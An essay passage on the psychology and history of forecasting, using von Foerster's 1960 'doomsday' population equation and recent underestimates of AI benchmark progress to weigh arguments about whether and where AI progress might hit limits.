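A second bias comes from judging how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked 152 people whether each of five letters, including K, appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common as the third letter, but 105 people chose the first for most of them, presumably because words are easier to recall by their first letter. Deliberate imagining has a similar effect. Shortly before the 1976 American presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. Each group rated its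 imagined winner's chances higher than the other group did.

Detail can make an imagined scenario seem more likely than it is. In 1982 Tversky and Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the following year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the same break in relations would follow. The second group's estimates were more than three times as high, although the second scenario includes the first and so can't be more probable.

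This bias favors futures that make good stories. Films and detailed scenarios about runaway machines make an intelligence explosion seem more likely, while a fresh memory of a chatbot's silly mistake makes a low limit on AI capability seem more likely. Slow, uneven progress that stops for dull reasons makes a poor story, so people probably underestimate its likelihood.

Experts' imagination can mislead them too. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, predicted that computers would replace radiologists within about five years. He was roughly right about the machines, but radiologists were not replaced. In a 2026 interview quoted in Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026), he gave two reasons. Cheaper readings led hospitals to do more scans, and he had formed a mistaken idea of the job from one former student, who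 disliked dealing with people and had taken a job that consisted only of reading scans.

### The forecast of infinite population in 2026

A formula fitted to data seems safer than a mental picture, but it can fail in much the same way. The population forecast that Thorstad uses as a warning came from three researchers at the University of Illinois. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, began with the observation that fruit flies in a bottle compete for food, so each fly reproduces less as the bottle fills up. People can communicate and cooperate. A larger population might therefore overcome more of nature's obstacles, and the growth rate would rise with the number of people, N:

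dN/dt = a × N^(1 + 1/k)

This is the standard growth equation with r = 1 + 1/k. They fitted it to 24 estimates of world population over nearly two thousand years and found a k of 0.99, which makes r about 2.01. Growth is then singular, and the solution is:

N = 179 billion / T^0.99

T is the number of years left until the date of infinite population, which von Foerster and his coauthors put at 2026.87 (mid-November 2026), give or take 5.5 years. The biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that they chose Friday the 13th as a joke because it was von Foerster's birthday.

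The curve fit the estimates closely, with a typical gap of about 7%. The prediction also seemed to become more accurate over time. Von Foerster and colleagues calculated that, with the population figures of the time, Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30.

The table compares the curve with the actual population at the start of three later years.

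| Year | Curve, billions | Actual, billions | Growth rate on the curve | Actual growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 | 2.9 | 3.2 | 1.6% | 2.3% |
| 1994 | 5.6 | 5.6 | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.8 | 14% | 1% |

The growth rate peaked in 1963, according to IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction*, only three years after the paper came out. The population was then ahead of the curve, and its lead took decades to disappear. In 1994, halfway between the forecast and the predicted date, the population was still almost exactly on the curve, although it was growing only half as fast as the curve required. Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* describes the population as ahead of schedule that year, while SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026) has it falling behind from about 1993, because the population was crossing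 the curve around then. Anyone who checked the forecast against population size alone would have thought it was doing well thirty years after the trend behind it had ended.

Families ended the trend by having fewer children, as contraception became easier to get, more women went to school and took jobs, and more people moved to cities. The equation has only one term for population and two constants, so it includes none of these changes, and all 24 estimates came from centuries in which more people had meant faster growth. Cohen, quoted in Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026), said, "He got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right". The margin of 5.5 years measured how precisely the data fixed the date if the equation held, not whether it would continue to hold.

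Run backward, the formula puts the first human about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. This showed that the formula must fail somewhere, but not that it would fail in the 1960s.

The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* (2026) recounts an objection from critics at the time, who pointed out that a population can't double in less than the nine months of a pregnancy. On the curve, doubling takes about half the time remaining before the predicted end, so the population would have broken this limit about a year and a half before then, at roughly 120 billion people. The limit was real, and critics knew in advance where it lay, but it had no effect on what happened because the population had stopped following the curve long before reaching it.

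The economist Javier Birchenall, looking back at the forecast in *Science* in October 2026, found nothing wrong with the mathematics but said the forecast mistakenly treated the conditions of one period as a lasting law. Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026) repeats his example of an observer in 200 BCE who extrapolates Neolithic growth and expects the world to reach today's population by the year 1000. According to Alto Adige's *Un flop la stima del 1960 sulla crescita record della popolazione*, Birchenall recommends the same caution about AI, where rapid progress can be real without leading to ever faster growth.

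This is somewhat unfair to von Foerster. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, argues that von Foerster's paper was tongue-in-cheek and that he expected some form of regulation to hold the population down. The paper claims only that population would approach infinity if it kept growing as before, and it recommends halving the birth rate, which has since fallen by slightly more than half.

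*1960* (Alexander 2019) describes a loop in which people produce technology and technology supports more people. The second step failed when richer societies stopped turning their wealth into children. AI could repair it by letting societies turn money into researchers directly. If so, the end of the population trend is not much evidence that an AI-driven trend would end the same way, although the owners of data centers might still decide not to build more.

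### Forecasters who expected too little

Most recent forecasts of AI have underestimated its progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. The public and superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting political events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they promised in six months took six to 18 months.

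| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's time horizon at 80% success | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

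The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess was that AI would solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published its agents' solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

Todd's explanation of these misses resembles the experiments on exponential growth. A benchmark score that rises from 2% to 4% has doubled, so the equivalent step from 10% is to 20%, but Todd had been thinking of it as a step to 12%. Todd had also been unsure whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and often guessed halfway between the old and new trends, which was a reasonable hedge but turned out too low.

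Some of the forecasts were too low, but most of the forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now. In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, Hanania accepts that those who predicted rapid gains in capability were right, and finds the lack of disruption more puzzling as a result.

A run of forecasts that were too low shows that the forecasters misjudged the recent trend, but not how long the trend will last. Todd's review therefore doesn't establish that doubts about AI progress are usually wrong or that any limit must be far away. The population forecast also illustrates this. During the 1960s and 1970s, von Foerster's curve was more accurate than the projections of professional demographers, who repeatedly expected too few people. A review of forecasts written in 1975 could have concluded, as Todd's did, that the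 cautious experts had been too low and the alarming curve had done best, even though the population growth rate had by then been falling for more than ten years.

Still, Todd's review is good evidence against treating an ability that feels out of reach as a sign of a limit. The researchers in the 2024 survey knew a great deal about AI, yet within two years it could do things they had thought were thirty years away.

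### Two pictures of intelligence

People who disagree about limits often start from different pictures of what intelligence is. In a 2008 essay, Yudkowsky complained that people imagine a scale with a village idiot at one end and Einstein at the other. He drew a much longer scale that also includes a mouse and a chimpanzee, on which the village idiot and Einstein are almost the same point and the line continues far past both. MIRI's reply to Chollet uses the same picture. Chollet had mocked the idea of intelligence as a superpower that lets its owners shape their surroundings almost supernaturally, and MIRI replied that this is a good description of a human from a chimpanzee's point of view.

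If we picture intelligence as a long scale on which humans occupy a narrow band, a limit just above Einstein seems absurd. It would be a strange coincidence for the scale to end so close to us. The only limit that feels natural is one set by physics, far above the human range.

The philosopher Magnus Vinding sees the ability to achieve goals as belonging mostly to a whole civilization. Sending a spacecraft to the Moon takes clever people, but also mines, factories, fuel, instruments and institutions. Humanity's tools and shared knowledge have grown over the past 20,000 years, but human brains have not, and some people who lived before then may have had brains 15% to 20% larger than today's average. People have also used tools to make better tools for centuries, so a gradual kind of recursive self-improvement was under way long before AI.

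In this picture a sudden explosion seems absurd, because it would require one part of a huge network to speed up everything else. The natural limits are bottlenecks such as energy and manufacturing, and they are close. Vinding points out that computers have been far better than people at arithmetic and memory for decades, while growth in the world economy slowed from over 5% a year in the 1960s to about 3% in the 2010s.

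Each picture is persuasive partly because of what it leaves out. Yudkowsky's line has no units, so whoever draws it chooses the distance between the chimpanzee and Einstein, and whether and how far the line continues past Einstein. Vinding's network makes every part look necessary, but it doesn't show how easily one part could substitute for another. The slowdown in the world economy is also ambiguous, since population growth was slowing over the same decades. If new ideas come from people, slower population growth would have slowed the economy even if thinking were the main bottleneck.

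MIRI answers the claim that ability is stored in civilization by pointing to Go. Human knowledge of the game also built up over many generations, in records and teachers, but AlphaGo Zero used none of it and reached a far higher level in three days by playing against itself. Civilization had no outside teacher either, so perhaps a machine could rediscover its knowledge in a similar way. The argument's weak point is that a game of Go gives an exact result in minutes, while much of what civilization knows came from crops, bridges and medicines that took years to succeed or fail.

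The pictures become more useful when people derive predictions from them. If individual thinking is the main bottleneck, growth should rise sharply once machines surpass people at most kinds of thinking. If it is one bottleneck among many, growth rates should change little even when machines surpass people at all of them. So far the economy looks more like Vinding's picture, while the speed-up that METR measured at Anthropic is closer to Yudkowsky's, perhaps because AI research depends less on slow physical steps than most of the economy does.

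### What intuition can still do

Carnot's theory began with an intuitive comparison between heat and water that drives a mill by falling from a higher level to a lower one. Since the power of a waterfall depends on its height, he suspected that the power of an engine depends on the difference in temperature. The comparison was wrong in one respect, because an engine uses up some of its heat while a mill doesn't use up water. But it led Carnot to the right quantity, and he then established the theory by proof.

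Intuition is also more reliable in some fields than in others. Kahneman and the psychologist Gary Klein, who had long disagreed about the value of expert judgment, concluded in 2009 that it deserves trust when the field has stable patterns and the expert has had plenty of practice with prompt feedback. A chess master's intuition about a position meets both conditions, and a researcher's intuition about which small experiment will work may meet them fairly well. Nobody has watched an intelligence explosion run to its end, so nobody has had the practice needed to develop reliable intuition about where one would stop.

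A hunch about a limit can still point to something worth measuring. Someone in 1960 who suspected that richer and better educated families would want fewer children could have checked birth rates, which had been falling in France since around 1800 and later fell in most of Europe. That evidence could not have shown when growth would slow, and the baby boom made it confusing, but unlike the 24 population totals, it concerned the cause of growth. Similarly, someone who suspects that AI will "hit a wall" has to name the input that will run short or the step that won't speed up, and then check whether it is already slowing down.
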